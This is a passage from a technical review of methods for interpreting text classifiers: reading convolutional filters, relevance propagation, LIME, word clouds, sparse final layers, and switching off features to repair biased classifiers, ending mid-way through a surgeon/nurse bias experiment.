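Across the filters of this network, the best real phrases scored about 30% less than the best possible combinations, so reading a filter straight from its weights can mislead. For example, the second-best word for slot 1 is *crt*, an old type of screen. Since *crt* rarely appears next to words that score highly in the other slots, its score hardly ever affects the feature and is more or less random. *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules* (2019) did read filters from their weights. Filters of width 1 gave lists with words such as *pointless*. For wider filters, it tried reading the lists as phrases and as separate words, and concluded that neither reading was entirely right.

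Part of the gap arises because one filter can respond to several families of phrases, each relying on different slots. Jacovi and colleagues took the phrases that scored above a filter's threshold and grouped them by their slot scores, using a clustering method that does not need the number of groups in advance. For one filter trained on Yelp reviews, the method found two groups, containing 83% and 17% of the phrases.

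| Phrase | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 83% |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 83% |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 17% |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 17% |

This filter counts towards the positive class. It responds to "go wrong" because Yelp reviewers mostly write "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". The negation is outside the three-word window, so someone who sees only the phrase would probably think the network has made a mistake.

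Filters also use slots to exclude phrases. To find the excluded ones, Jacovi and colleagues took high-scoring phrases and searched for low-scoring ones that differ in one word. (The network treats *I'm* as two words.)

| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *'m* 2.59 | *really* 1.86 | *pleased* 5.05 | 9.50 |
| *'m* 2.59 | *not* −3.40 | *pleased* 5.05 | 4.24 |
| *'m* 2.59 | *really* 1.86 | *upset* −1.14 | 3.31 |

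In "'m not pleased", *pleased* still contributes its full 5.05, but *not* subtracts 3.40. A reader can see this from the slot scores but not from a list of winning phrases, because suppressed phrases seldom win. The reader can also look up the scores of *hardly* and *good* to tell whether "hardly good" would activate a filter for negated praise.

Jacovi and colleagues propose describing each filter by its class, its threshold and its families of phrases, with suppressed phrases listed beside the ones they resemble. This description is much longer than a label such as "praise", but it includes details that the label would omit, such as the phrase "go wrong".

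### Dividing a feature's value among the words

In a network with more than one layer, a feature has no fixed word scores, but layer-wise relevance propagation can calculate scores for one text at a time. Researchers developed the method in 2015 for image classifiers, and *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to text. They start with the score of a class and pass it back through the network. Each unit divides what it receives among its inputs, in proportion to how much each contributed. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues start from a feature instead, so the scores explain the feature rather than the prediction.

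Suppose unit k has n inputs and the value x_k = g(Σⱼ xⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ). Input j contributes its own product and an equal share of the bias:

zⱼₖ = xⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ/n

If unit k has the relevance Rₖ, it passes this much to input j:

Rⱼ←ₖ = zⱼₖ / (ε + Σᵢ zᵢₖ) × Rₖ

The sum runs over all n inputs, and ε is a small number that stabilises the division (10⁻⁷ in these experiments). An input's relevance is the total it receives from all the units above it.

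For example, suppose a made-up extractor with two hidden units receives the text "not very good". Each word counts as 1, the biases are 0, and ε is too small to matter.

h₁ = ReLU(very + 3 × good) = 4

h₂ = ReLU(2 × not + good) = 3

f = h₁ − h₂ = 1

The feature's relevance is its value, 1. The two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, contributed 4 and −3 to that value, so they receive relevances of 4 and −3. A quarter of h₁'s relevance goes to *very* and three quarters to *good*. Two thirds of h₂'s relevance goes to *not* and one third to *good*.

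| Word | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| very | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| good | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| **Sum** | **4** | **−3** | **1** |

The three scores add up to the feature's value. In a real network, each word is a vector, and the word's relevance is the sum of its coordinates' relevance scores. At a max-pooling step, the position with the largest value receives all the relevance. For a feature of the one-layer convolutional network, the procedure therefore returns the phrase with the largest value, with each word's slot score and a share of the bias. The procedure adds nothing to the simple lookup for this network, and is useful only for deeper or recurrent extractors.

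Variants of the rule differ in small ways that can change the result. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) give ε the same sign as the sum, so that adding it can't bring a negative sum to zero. By default, they also leave the bias out of the inputs' shares, so the scores no longer add up exactly.

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze point out that dividing each contribution by the sum reverses the signs when the sum is negative. If four inputs contribute −3, 2, 1 and −1, the sum is −1 and the proportions are 3, −2, −1 and 1, so the input that lowered the sum most gets the largest positive share. They divide by the sum of the absolute values instead, which gives −0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and −0.14. But the problem mostly goes away for features. Tanh turns a sum of −1 into −0.76, and multiplying the proportions by this negative value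 restores the right signs. ReLU turns a negative sum into 0, which leaves nothing to divide among the inputs. The problem remains for a sigmoid output, which is positive even when the sum is negative.

LSTMs need another rule, because their gates multiply one number by another. Arras and colleagues give the gate no relevance and pass all of it to the number the gate multiplies. If a gate of 0.1 reduces a stored value of 5 to 0.5, the words that produced the stored value share the whole 0.5. A word that affected the feature only by nearly closing the gate gets no relevance. Treating gates as ordinary units seems worse, though. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) cites evidence that the method then works poorly on LSTMs.

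### Deleting words

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, scores the words in a text without using the network's weights. It deletes random words to make many shortened versions of the text, runs the network on each and records the output. Then it fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which words are present, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. Each word's score is its coefficient in this model.

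In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) applied LIME to features by recording a feature's activation instead of a class probability. For image networks, they ranked the pictures by how strongly they activated a feature and then ran LIME on the top ones. For BERT, they ran it on every sentence of a validation set and averaged each word's coefficients over the sentences containing it. Using only the most activating texts takes less computation and shows what raises the activation, but it can miss the words that lower it. One run of the smaller BERT model yields all 768 features, so the same shortened texts can be used for every feature.

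We can compare the two methods on the small network from the previous section, where h = ReLU(good + not − 1) and f = good − 2h. For the text "not good", f is −1.

| Method | *not* | *good* |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, bias shared among the inputs | −1 | 0 |
| Relevance, bias left out | −2 | −1 |
| LIME, all four versions weighted equally | −1 | 0 |
| LIME, only versions with at most one word deleted | −2 | −1 |

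All four rows correctly give *not* a negative score. But *good* scores 0 in two rows and below 0 in the other two, and no row shows that *good* alone would raise the feature to 1. One number per word cannot describe an interaction between words. Settings that look like technical details, such as the treatment of the bias or the weighting of the versions, can also change a word's score from 0 to −1.

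Because the deletions are random, LIME can give different scores each time. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) lists this instability as a known weakness. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derived the values the coefficients approach as the number of versions grows, and found them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees, but a transformer feature is neither. Deleting words also produces strings such as "I this movie", and a feature's response to these may be weak evidence of how it responds to normal sentences.

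### Word clouds and their losses

With 10,000 training texts and 30 features, there are 300,000 sets of scores, too many to read. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues condense them into word clouds. For a convolutional feature, the cloud contains the phrases that max-pooling selected in the training texts, with higher-valued phrases in larger type. One of their clouds contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Wong and colleagues make one cloud of the 30 words with the highest average scores and another of words that lower the feature's value. For one BERT feature, *marvel* is in the first cloud and *failure*, *hype* and *irritating* are in the second.

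A person can take in a word cloud in seconds, and crowd workers could rate the clouds for convolutional features well enough to pick out useful features. But a cloud of single words loses their order, so a reader who sees *not* and *good* cannot tell whether the feature responds to "not good" or to the two words separately. Phrases keep the order within the window but lose everything outside it, so "can't go wrong" can become "go wrong". Excerpts from transformer inputs also lose context. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) test a tool for dictionary features and note that a snippet may activate a feature differently when a user types it in without the rest of its text.

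Word clouds are worst at showing negation. A cloud built only from winning phrases omits suppressed ones, and averaging can also hide the word *not*. In the LSTM that Arras and colleagues studied in 2017, *not* counted towards the class "very negative" before *funny* or *good*, but against it before *horrible*. If a feature behaves in the same way, the average for *not* may be close to zero, and the cloud will omit the word even though it matters in many sentences.

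Whether rare patterns appear in a cloud depends on how its entries are ranked. If phrases are ranked by value, a small family can still appear. The best "go wrong" phrase has slot scores that sum to 9.90, almost as much as the 10.01 for "was super intriguing", but a family with slightly lower values would be left out. Ranking by average score can instead give rare words too much prominence. The average for a word that occurs once is based on a single sentence, so one odd result can put it in the top 30. Neither kind of cloud can show patterns that never occur in the collection.

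### Why the clouds failed for LSTM features

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also made clouds for their bidirectional LSTM. Its features can be positive or negative, so each one needed two clouds. For the positive cloud, they took the three words with the highest relevance from every training text, and for the negative cloud the three with the lowest. People rated the clouds of both networks, and the researchers used the ratings to divide each network's 30 features into three groups of ten. If the clouds are accurate, switching off the group with the best ratings should reduce performance the most. The table gives the results on Yelp reviews as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

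| Features switched off | Convolutional network | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.799 |
| Ten with the best ratings | 0.676 | 0.798 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten with the worst ratings | 0.743 | 0.793 |

The convolutional scores are in the expected order. For the LSTM, removing the ten best-rated features made almost no difference, and removing the middle ten did the most harm. On a second task, sorting product reviews into four categories, the LSTM's scores were in the expected order, but the top and middle groups differed by only 0.005. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspected that the word clouds did not describe the LSTM's features accurately, and called understanding recurrent features for text classification an open problem.

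This is weaker evidence against the clouds than it looks, because the LSTM's features were highly redundant. Switching off any two of the three groups together lowered the Yelp score by less than 0.04. With so much overlap, even perfect ratings might not predict which group's removal would lower the score most.

Still, there are good reasons why the clouds would work better for convolutional features. A convolutional feature depends on one short phrase, which the cloud shows whole. An LSTM unit's value at any position can depend on every word read so far, which three separate words summarize poorly. The selection also takes three words from each text even if none matters much. This resembles the problem of accidental n-grams, but here no threshold removes the irrelevant words. The method also underestimates the influence of words that act through gates.

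The relevance scores are probably not the main problem. They gave sensible results when Arras and colleagues applied them to the class scores of another bidirectional LSTM. When all the words in 2,210 test sentences were ranked by relevance for the class "very positive", the top of the list included *funnier*, *charm* and *gorgeous*, and the bottom included *forgettable* and *overblown*. A method based on squared gradients, which have no sign, put *broken-down* first. However, the reader already knows what a class score means but is still trying to find out what a feature means.

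Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggested replacing tanh with ReLU inside the LSTM, so that features are never negative and one cloud is enough. The features would still depend on earlier words. Methods that score whole phrases address that dependence more directly. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes ways of splitting an LSTM's output into contributions from words and phrases. One of these, contextual decomposition, identifies negation. In one study, a simple program that searched for the highest-scoring phrases approximated the LSTM's decisions, with some errors. These methods explain outputs, but they could also be applied to features, because an LSTM's hidden units are sums and products of the same kind. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes lists of the words to which a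 single hidden unit responds most strongly, but these lose context, as the clouds do.

### Transformer features

Relevance propagation needed further rules for transformers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to measure the association between any two units of a transformer, but used it to find important attention heads and did not trace relevance back to the input words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions did not pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks. Rules from 2024 cover more of the network, and *CRANE* (2026) uses them to trace a language model's output back to its feed-forward neurons. The same rules could trace a feature back to the input words, but these studies had other aims.

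Much of the later work instead shows people or language models the texts that activate a unit most. This is simple for neurons because they have a value at every token, so the tokens with the highest values can be highlighted. BERT's feature vector has only one value per feature for the whole text, at the marker's position. Ranking texts by that value shows which ones activate the feature most, but a method like LIME is needed to identify the words responsible.

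*Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (2024) takes the top few per cent of sentences in such a ranking for a neuron and assigns the neuron whatever descriptors occur frequently among them. But the top sentences may have a lot in common. If they are all favourable restaurant reviews, they will share praise, food and the past tense, and the ranking cannot show which of these the neuron responds to. Wong and colleagues had this problem with pictures, and showed people examples from two different classes that activated the same feature. A pattern that appears in both sets is more likely to be the one the feature captures. For texts, one could compare restaurant reviews with book reviews in the same way.

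Recent methods also try to keep different patterns apart, as Jacovi and colleagues did with their clusters. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron into channels, each with its own tokens and example texts. A language model describes each channel separately, then combines the descriptions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a language model the documents with the highest and lowest activations and marks the words with the strongest activations. The model is also warned that some units respond to a few specific words, while others are active on most words of a sentence that fits the pattern. A word cloud would suit the first kind of unit, but for the second it would just be a list of ordinary words.

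Another option is to put convolutional filters on top of a transformer. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) applies filters with max-pooling to ready-made text embeddings, so each feature's value again comes from the phrase with the highest filter output, for example a phrase of five tokens. But if the embeddings come from a transformer, each token's vector already contains information from the rest of the text. The phrase alone then does not explain the feature's value, because the same five tokens can give a high value in one document and a low value in another.

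## What does the dense layer say once its features are understood?

Suppose people have correctly described every feature of a classifier for restaurant reviews. The dense layer is then a table of simple arithmetic. The made-up table below has three features and no biases, and its values come from a single review.

| Description | Value | Weight for positive | Weight for negative | Difference | Contribution |
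|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the food | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 1.6 | +1.92 |
| Complaints about the wait | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.8 | −1.4 | −0.70 |
| Plans to come back | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | +0.40 |
| **Lead of the positive class** | | | | | **+1.62** |

The positive class scores 1.10 and the negative class −0.52, so the positive class leads by 1.62. With two classes, softmax gives the positive class a probability equal to the sigmoid of this lead, or 0.835. The last column splits the lead among the features by multiplying each feature's value by the difference between its two weights.

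The review counts as positive mainly because it praises the food. If the third feature were zero, the lead would fall to 1.22 and the probability to 0.77. The complaint feature would have to rise above 1.66 to change the class. These statements are exact for the dense layer, which only multiplies and adds before the softmax, but they are less certain for texts. Deleting "we'll be back" might change the other features too, and perhaps no real review raises the complaint feature that high.

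Contributions are additive in the lead but not in the probability. Here, removing a contribution of 0.40 lowers the probability by about six percentage points. With a lead of 4.40, the same removal would lower it only from 0.988 to 0.982. In both cases, the removal divides the odds by e^0.4, or about 1.5.

### Differences between classes

The table uses differences because a single weight has no meaning by itself. If someone adds a number cⱼ to feature j's weight in every row of W, and does this for all features, each class's score goes up by the same amount, s = c₁f₁ + … + c_d f_d. Softmax cancels it:

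e^(z₁+s) / (e^(z₁+s) + e^(z₂+s)) = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

The data therefore cannot determine the individual weights, as Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) point out in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, a paper on fitting linear classifiers.

One feature in the convolutional network of Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had a weight of 0.209 for positive reviews and 0.385 for negative ones. Each unit of the feature therefore lowered the positive class's lead by 0.176, although the positive weight alone would suggest evidence of a good review. Some crowd workers thought its word cloud fitted the positive class, so its apparent meaning did not match its use. Another feature had weights of smaller magnitude, 0.137 and −0.135, but a larger effect on the lead, 0.272 per unit.

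Much of the two weights, 0.209 and 0.385, probably comes from their random starting values. For one text, training with the usual error changes feature j's weight for class k in proportion to (pₖ − yₖ)fⱼ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. With two classes, these changes are equal and opposite, so the sum of the two weights stays at its starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. Half of that sum is 0.297, and training produced the remaining −0.088 and +0.088.

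With more than two classes, a feature can matter a lot when comparing one pair of classes and hardly at all when comparing another. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with positive, negative and neutral reviews, an exclamation mark raises the positive score by 8.8 relative to neutral, but by only 0.4 relative to negative. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so a reader usually has to choose which two classes to compare.

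Rescaling the weights can hide how much a feature matters. For their task with four product categories, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues rescaled each feature's weights to run from 0 to 1 and used the results to score people's answers. This correctly ignores any constant added to all four weights, but it also gives weights of 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 the same rescaled values as weights of 0, 1, 1 and 2.

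Wong and colleagues used contributions to explain the errors of an image classifier. For every misclassified image, they subtracted each feature's weight for the correct class from its weight for the predicted class, then multiplied the difference by the feature's value. Setting the feature with the largest result to zero corrected 26% of the errors. People who saw a picture of what this feature responds to, but not the class names, said that it matched the misclassified image about 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

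### Zero or average

A contribution of +1.92 is relative to a text in which the feature is zero. Such texts may be rare, because max-pooling often gives every feature a nonzero value in a long review. Suppose the three features average 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2 across all reviews.

| Description | Contribution compared with zero | Contribution compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the food | +1.92 | +0.32 |
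| Complaints about the wait | −0.70 | −0.56 |
| Plans to come back | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Lead of an average review | | +1.56 |
| **Sum** | **+1.62** | **+1.62** |

Compared with the average review, this one stands out most for its complaints, and its praise for the food is fairly ordinary. Both columns are correct. The first shows the effect of setting a feature to zero, and the second better explains why the classifier treats one review differently from others.

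Wong and colleagues standardise each feature to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one before they fit a dense layer of their own. A value of zero then means that the feature is at its average. Standardising also replaces the features' arbitrary scales with a common one, so a weight gives the effect of a change of one standard deviation. A feature that is nearly always zero can still have a large weight but rarely matter.

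### Features that move together

Suppose the classifier has two features that both respond to praise for the food and always have the same value. Then only the sum of their weights affects the output. Each number in the pairs below is the difference between a feature's positive and negative weights, as in the first table.

| Weight of feature A | Weight of feature B | Sum | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
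|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.6 |
| 5.0 | −3.4 | 1.6 | 36.56 | 8.4 |

All three pairs give every text in the training data the same probability. But a reader of the last row would wrongly conclude that feature B, described as "praise for the food", counts against the positive class. The description and the weight are both correct, but the weight can't be interpreted by itself because feature B is never active on its own.

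The penalty used in training determines which pair of weights the model ends up with. The ridge penalty, which is based on the squares of the weights, is lowest for 0.8 and 0.8. Friedman and colleagues note that ridge gives each of k identical features 1/k of the weight that one would get alone. The lasso penalty, which is based on the absolute values, is the same for the first two rows. In practice, lasso tends to keep one of several closely related features and drop the rest, so a weight of zero can mean either that a feature is useless or that a near-copy was kept instead.

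Features are seldom exact copies of each other, but many are close. The training data then determine their separate weights only loosely, because the features differ in only a few texts. If they differ more often in later texts, for instance because spammers have changed their wording, a pair of weights like 5.0 and −3.4 can produce very strange results.

### Fitting a sparse dense layer

Thirty features fit in a table of moderate length, but the smaller BERT model has 768. Even if each one is described correctly, the features at the top of the list may explain only a small part of the prediction. If five features contribute 0.1 each and the other 763 contribute 0.01 each, the top five add 0.5 to the lead and the rest add 7.63. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in image classifiers whose last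 layer works on named concepts. It calls a model "basically a black-box" if the most important concepts contribute much less than all the others combined.

Wong and colleagues responded by leaving the extractor as it was and fitting a new dense layer with few non-zero weights. They used the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. For classification, the best weights and biases minimise

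−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | fᵢ) + λ Σ_c Σⱼ [(1 − α) w²_cj / 2 + α |w_cj|]

The first part is the usual error, averaged over N texts, where p(yᵢ | fᵢ) is the probability that the layer assigns to the correct class of text i. The second part adds a penalty for every weight. A larger λ increases this penalty, and α sets the mixture, from pure ridge at 0 to pure lasso at 1.

The absolute values produce weights of exactly zero. This is easiest to see in linear regression with standardised features, where Friedman and colleagues update one weight at a time. If z is the best value for the weight without a penalty, given the current values of all the others, the new weight is

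sign(z) × max(|z| − λα, 0) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.99, a z of 0.50 becomes 0.40, and a z of 0.08 becomes 0. With α = 0, which is pure ridge, the 0.08 would shrink only to 0.07. Ridge shrinks weights but almost never sets one to zero. The small ridge part at α = 0.99 is useful because it gives nearly identical features similar weights and keeps the solution from switching between them.

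The fitting starts with a λ so large that all weights are zero. It then lowers λ in steps to a thousandth of that value, which yields 100 layers ranging from empty to nearly full. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. They wrote their own solver because existing ones were too slow for large networks. On 50,000 images, their solver took 33 minutes, while a standard program took almost 13 hours.

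### What the largest weights explain

Wong and colleagues tested how much of a classifier a short list of features can explain. They measured accuracy using only the five features with the largest weights, then using only the remaining features. All the classifiers in the table are BERT models. The first classifies the sentiment of sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and the others detect kinds of abuse in Wikipedia comments. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

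| Task | Dense, all | Dense, top five | Dense, rest | Sparse, all | Sparse, top five | Sparse, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST) | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Toxic | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |
| Insult | 72.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| Severely toxic | 71.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 67.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

On SST, the original layer gets 53.1% accuracy using only the five features with the largest weights, and it does just as well without them. Describing those five features would therefore explain almost nothing about how the model classifies reviews. In the sparse layer, five features give 90.4%, about one point below the full original layer. Both layers use the same 768 features, so the information was already available in a handful of them, but ordinary training had spread the weight over many overlapping ones.

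Accuracies of exactly 50.0% need caution because the comment test sets contain equal numbers of both classes, so a classifier that gives every comment the same label gets exactly 50%. Removing hundreds of features can shift all the classifier's outputs in one direction. If the bias stays the same, every comment can end up on one side of the threshold, even though the remaining features may still rank the comments sensibly. For insults, the original layer drops to 50.0% both with only the top five features and with all the others, which looks more like a shifted threshold than missing information. The test does show that the features with the largest weights do not adequately summarize the original layer, but it is weaker evidence that they carry no useful information.

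Five features are not always enough for the sparse layer either. In three of the twelve toxicity classifiers that Wong and colleagues tested, the sparse layer's top five features also scored 50.0%, although the whole layer scored well above that.

The selected features also seem easier to interpret. In the original layer, one of the three features weighted most heavily toward positive sentiment had a word cloud full of negative words. In the sparse layer, all three clouds were positive. One would expect such a mismatch between weight and words in a layer with many overlapping features, where one large weight may offset another.

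However, a sparse layer is a new classifier. If it replaces the old layer, its weights explain the model's actual decisions, though accuracy falls slightly. Otherwise, it only suggests which features the extractor makes available, and it may omit a feature that the old layer relies on because it uses a nearly identical one instead.

Wong and colleagues tested this difference by replacing words. They took a sentence that the model judged positive, chose a feature that one of its words activated, and replaced that word with one from the feature's negative cloud. When "something likable about the marquis" became "something irritating about the marquis", the score fell from 0.73 to 0.34. Such replacements changed the sparse layer's answer 73% of the time and the original layer's 52% of the time. Swapping *likable* for *irritating* should change the answer of almost any sentiment classifier, so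 the 73% is weak evidence by itself. The 21-point gap is better evidence that the sparse layer's features are a better guide to its own behaviour than to the original layer's.

### Predicting the classifier's choice

People should also be able to predict what a readable layer will do. Wong and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, so the result is only indirect evidence about text. Each participant saw pictures of five features that the layer used for one class, with their weights but without the class name. The participant then chose which of three photographs the model would rate most likely to belong to that class.

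| Correct photograph | Original layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Belongs to the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Belongs to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

Random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time. In the last row, the photograph the model scored highest came from a different class, so participants could not succeed just by matching similar objects. They still did far better with the sparse layer than with the dense one.

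Part of the advantage comes from how much of each layer the participants saw. The sparse layer used 39 features per class on average, so five were a reasonable sample. The original layer has 2,048, so five leave out most of the evidence, even though the researchers drew only from features with substantial weights. The comparison is still fair, since nobody would look at 2,048 pictures. But 63% is far from complete understanding, and choosing among three photographs is easier than predicting one class out of 1,000.

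### A bias with its sign reversed

The most practical result for text came from two toxicity classifiers. Toxic-BERT was known to treat mentions of identity groups, such as religions and nationalities, as signs of toxicity. Its successor, Debiased-BERT, received training meant to remove this bias. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to each classifier and read the word clouds of its features.

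For Toxic-BERT, identity words made up 27% of the word clouds for features that counted towards "toxic". The bias was harder to see in the original layer, where identity words made up only 7.5% of the words for the ten most heavily weighted features. For Debiased-BERT, identity words no longer appeared in the clouds for "toxic" features, but they made up 43% of the clouds for "non-toxic" features. The model had apparently learned to treat a mention of a religion as evidence that a comment was harmless.

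To check this, the researchers added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly. The sparse model then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic. The original Debiased-BERT, with its own dense layer, classified 62.2% of the same altered comments as non-toxic. So the problem found through the sparse layer also affected the model people were using.

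The percentages may make the effect look larger than it is. In the paper's three examples, the score started at 0.51 or 0.52 and fell by 0.03 to 0.06, just enough to cross the 0.5 threshold. If many toxic comments score that close to the threshold, a small drop is enough to reclassify a lot of them. Adding a neutral word such as *table* would be a useful control. Still, the change went in the direction expected from the word clouds, which a check for identity words on the toxic side alone would have missed. Earlier researchers had measured Toxic-BERT's bias by collecting comments labeled with the groups they mention, whereas the sparse layer needed no such labels.

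### Newer sparse layers

Most of the direct successors are image classifiers. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) criticises the solver of Wong and colleagues for choosing features one step at a time and for leaving classes hard to compare. On photographs of 200 bird species, a layer from that solver with about five features per class still used 809 features in total. The number of features per class varied, and each weight was a different decimal.

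QPM allows only weights of 0 and 1. It selects 50 features and gives each species exactly five, so a class's score is the sum of its five features and each feature serves 20 species on average. An optimisation program chooses the features and assigns them to classes together. The researchers then fix these assignments and continue training the extractor so that the features adapt to them. Two classes are easy to compare because the features they share cancel. In one example, a Rottweiler and a Doberman share four features, and the model distinguishes them only by the head.

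Pairs of classes that differ in a single feature were rare in QPM. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) makes them more common by requiring similar classes to share all but one feature, and keeps 99% of the accuracy of ordinary networks. For example, it separates two kinds of cowbird by a feature for a red eye. If a photograph doesn't show the eye clearly, the model can return a set of similar black birds instead of a single guess. *DINO-QPM* (2026) puts the same kind of layer on a large pretrained vision model.

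These tables make the weights about as readable as weights can be, but they don't guarantee that the features match anything a person could name. Norrenbrock and colleagues say such a match is very difficult to measure, and they concentrate on properties such as how compact and how varied the features are.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) describes a layer without negative weights. At the same sparsity, it was generally more accurate than the sparse layers of Wong and colleagues, and it reached 75.7% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 0.24% of its weights in use. With softmax, evidence for one class still counts against the others, even when no weight is negative. Any dense layer can be made non-negative without changing its probabilities by adding the same large enough number to a feature's weight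 in every row, so the benefit to someone reading the layer must come from the weights that are zero.

De Santis and colleagues still use the 2021 solver to fit their last layer, but they count the concepts that contribute to each decision instead of the weights each class has. This count is closer to what someone reading a single explanation has to deal with, because a concept with a non-zero weight may contribute nothing to a particular picture.

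Recent work on language models has extended sparsity beyond the last layer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined transformers in which most weights throughout the network are zero. In two such models, about 15% and 10% of the sampled non-zero weights passed a test of interpretability that included text held out from the first round, compared with about 1% in a dense model of similar size. The weights with the largest effects passed much more often, and in a sparse model most of them passed. Sparsity might therefore make the extractor of a text classifier partly readable too, though most of the sampled non-zero weights in the sparse models failed the test.

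## Can people repair a classifier by switching features off?

Someone who reads the dense layer and finds a feature that shouldn't count can set that feature's weights to zero. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues based a repair procedure on this idea, called FIND ("feature investigation and disabling"). The procedure also tests their claim about understanding, since people who misread the features would presumably switch off the wrong ones.

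### Masking and retraining

Crowd workers look at the word cloud of each feature and choose the class it fits, or answer that it could be either. The researchers switch a feature off if the majority's answer differs from the class that the feature supports in the weight matrix W. The table illustrates this with made-up weights for a classifier that sorts posts into atheism and Christianity.

| Word cloud | Weight for atheism | Weight for Christianity | Workers' answer | Result |
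|---|---|---|---|---|
| atheists, science | 0.8 | −0.6 | Atheism | Stays on |
| church, the Lord | −0.5 | 0.7 | Christianity | Stays on |
| Keith, Gregg | 0.6 | −0.4 | Could be either | Off |
| pray for, my faith | 0.3 | −0.2 | Christianity | Off |

The names in the third row may belong to people who posted a lot about atheism, but they are no reason to put a new post in that class. In the fourth row, the word cloud fits one class, but the dense layer counts the feature towards the other.

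To switch features off, the researchers multiply W, entry by entry, by a matrix Q of the same size:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Every entry of Q starts at 1. Setting column i to zero removes feature i from the score of every class. The researchers then keep the extractor and Q fixed and retrain the dense layer on the original training data.

Without the fixed mask, retraining would give the names their weight back, because they still predict the class in the training data. Retraining also lets the other weights and the biases adjust to the removal. If another feature responds partly to the same names, its weight may increase, and the classifier then recovers some of what people wanted to remove.

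All the main experiments used the small convolutional network with 30 features. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, answered each question. The researchers trained and repaired three networks for each task and averaged the results, so one task required about 900 answers.

### Ratings and lost accuracy

The first experiment tested whether the workers' answers were meaningful. The researchers trained networks on only 500 Yelp reviews or 100 Amazon product reviews, so that some features would be useful and others would only fit quirks of those few texts. For Yelp, the workers used a five-point scale to rate whether a feature's word cloud conveyed positive or negative sentiment. The feature scored up to 2 if the answer matched the feature's weights and down to −2 if the answer contradicted them.

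The average scores determined the three groups of ten features from the comparison with the LSTM. The table gives the macro F1 scores with only one group left on.

| Features left on | Yelp | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten with the best ratings | 0.705 | 0.754 |
| Middle ten | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| Ten with the worst ratings | 0.599 | 0.556 |

The order is right on both tasks, and on Yelp the ten best features do nearly as well as all 30. (These scores are somewhat higher than the plain averages of the class scores, perhaps because the researchers averaged precision and recall before combining them. For the worst-rated Yelp features, the plain average would be 0.51.)

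The experiment gives weaker evidence that switching off the worst features helps. On Yelp the score rose by only about one point, with a standard deviation of four points across the three runs. On the Amazon reviews it fell slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821, so even poorly rated features held some useful information.

### Surgeons and nurses

In the second experiment, people tried to reduce gender bias in a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether someone is a surgeon or a nurse. The two occupations have different shares of men and women, so classifiers tend to use gender as a clue and often misclassify female surgeons and male nurses.

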